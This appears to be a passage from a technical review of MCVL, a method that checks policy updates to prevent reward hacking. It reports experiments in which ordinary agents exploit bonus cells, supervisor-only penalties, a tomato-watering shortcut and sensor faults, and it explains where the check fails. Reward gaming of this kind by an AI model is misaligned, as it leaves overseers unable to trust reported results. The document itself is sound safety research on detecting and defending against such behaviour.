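Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In one gridworld, Box Moving, the agent steps on arrows to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom pays 5 each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent learns to step on that cell repeatedly and moves the box down. The other gridworlds involve a penalty that applies only when a supervisor is present, a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, and a switch that makes rocks pay more than diamonds. The robots can earn a bonus from a hidden button or a simulated sensor fault.

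The ordinary agents hacked the reward. MCVL's final performance on all seven tasks was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward, with ten random seeds per task. In a version of Box Moving where the bonus didn't conflict with the goal, MCVL rejected nothing and learned the best policy.

In the tomato task, MCVL avoided the hack only when the scoring runs used a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really watered.

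Three of the ablations bear on refitting:

- **Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking.** The agent's behaviour changes only after its value function has begun to favour the hack, and by then the reward model favours it too. MCVL's forecasts on the gridworlds therefore run 5,000 updates ahead.
- **Freezing the reward model and dropping the check was often enough.** This version matched the agent trained on the true reward on five of the seven tasks. It failed on the supervisor task, where nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst seed of the agent trained on the true reward. In one run with a simulated ant, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted return was far above anything achievable.
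- **A reward model that kept learning without the check was not worth testing.** Opryshko and colleagues explain that it would simply fit the hacking bonus and end up like the ordinary agent.

The second result is the best direct evidence for freezing the predictor, but it also shows the over-optimization that Cui and colleagues warn about. Both results come from small networks on short tasks.

#### Hack-free seed data

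MCVL needs initial data without hacks, because otherwise its reward model cannot distinguish progress from exploitation. For the gridworlds, the experimenters collected this data in a safe version of each task with the exploit removed. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never trigger the bonus. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for MCVL to avoid the hack in every run, but without any such steps it hacked like the ordinary agent.

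A developer who doesn't know the exploit cannot remove it from the task. Random behaviour might still give hack-free data if the exploit takes several deliberate steps, but a random language agent would also complete almost no tasks, so the data would provide little information about honest success.

The check can fail if the seed data already contain the exploit's reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collected boosts instead of finishing the course. If the reward model had learned to predict high reward for the boosts, the check would not catch that behaviour.

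If the scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected return, MCVL provably rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the running example, switching to the setup step at a 30% follow-through rate lowers the real success rate from 50% to 31.5%. To guarantee rejection, the scores would have to be accurate to within about 0.09, both for the current agent and for the agent that would result from learning the hack.

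On a long agent task, the payoff would trigger most checks, because a setup step earns no surprising reward. Keeping the payoff out of the data would keep the follow-through rate low, and the setup step would never gain credit. An honest success on a hard task is also surprising, so MCVL would have to check those rollouts too. On the robot tasks, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Each check trains two copies of the agent, which for a large language model would take far more compute than the rollout being checked.
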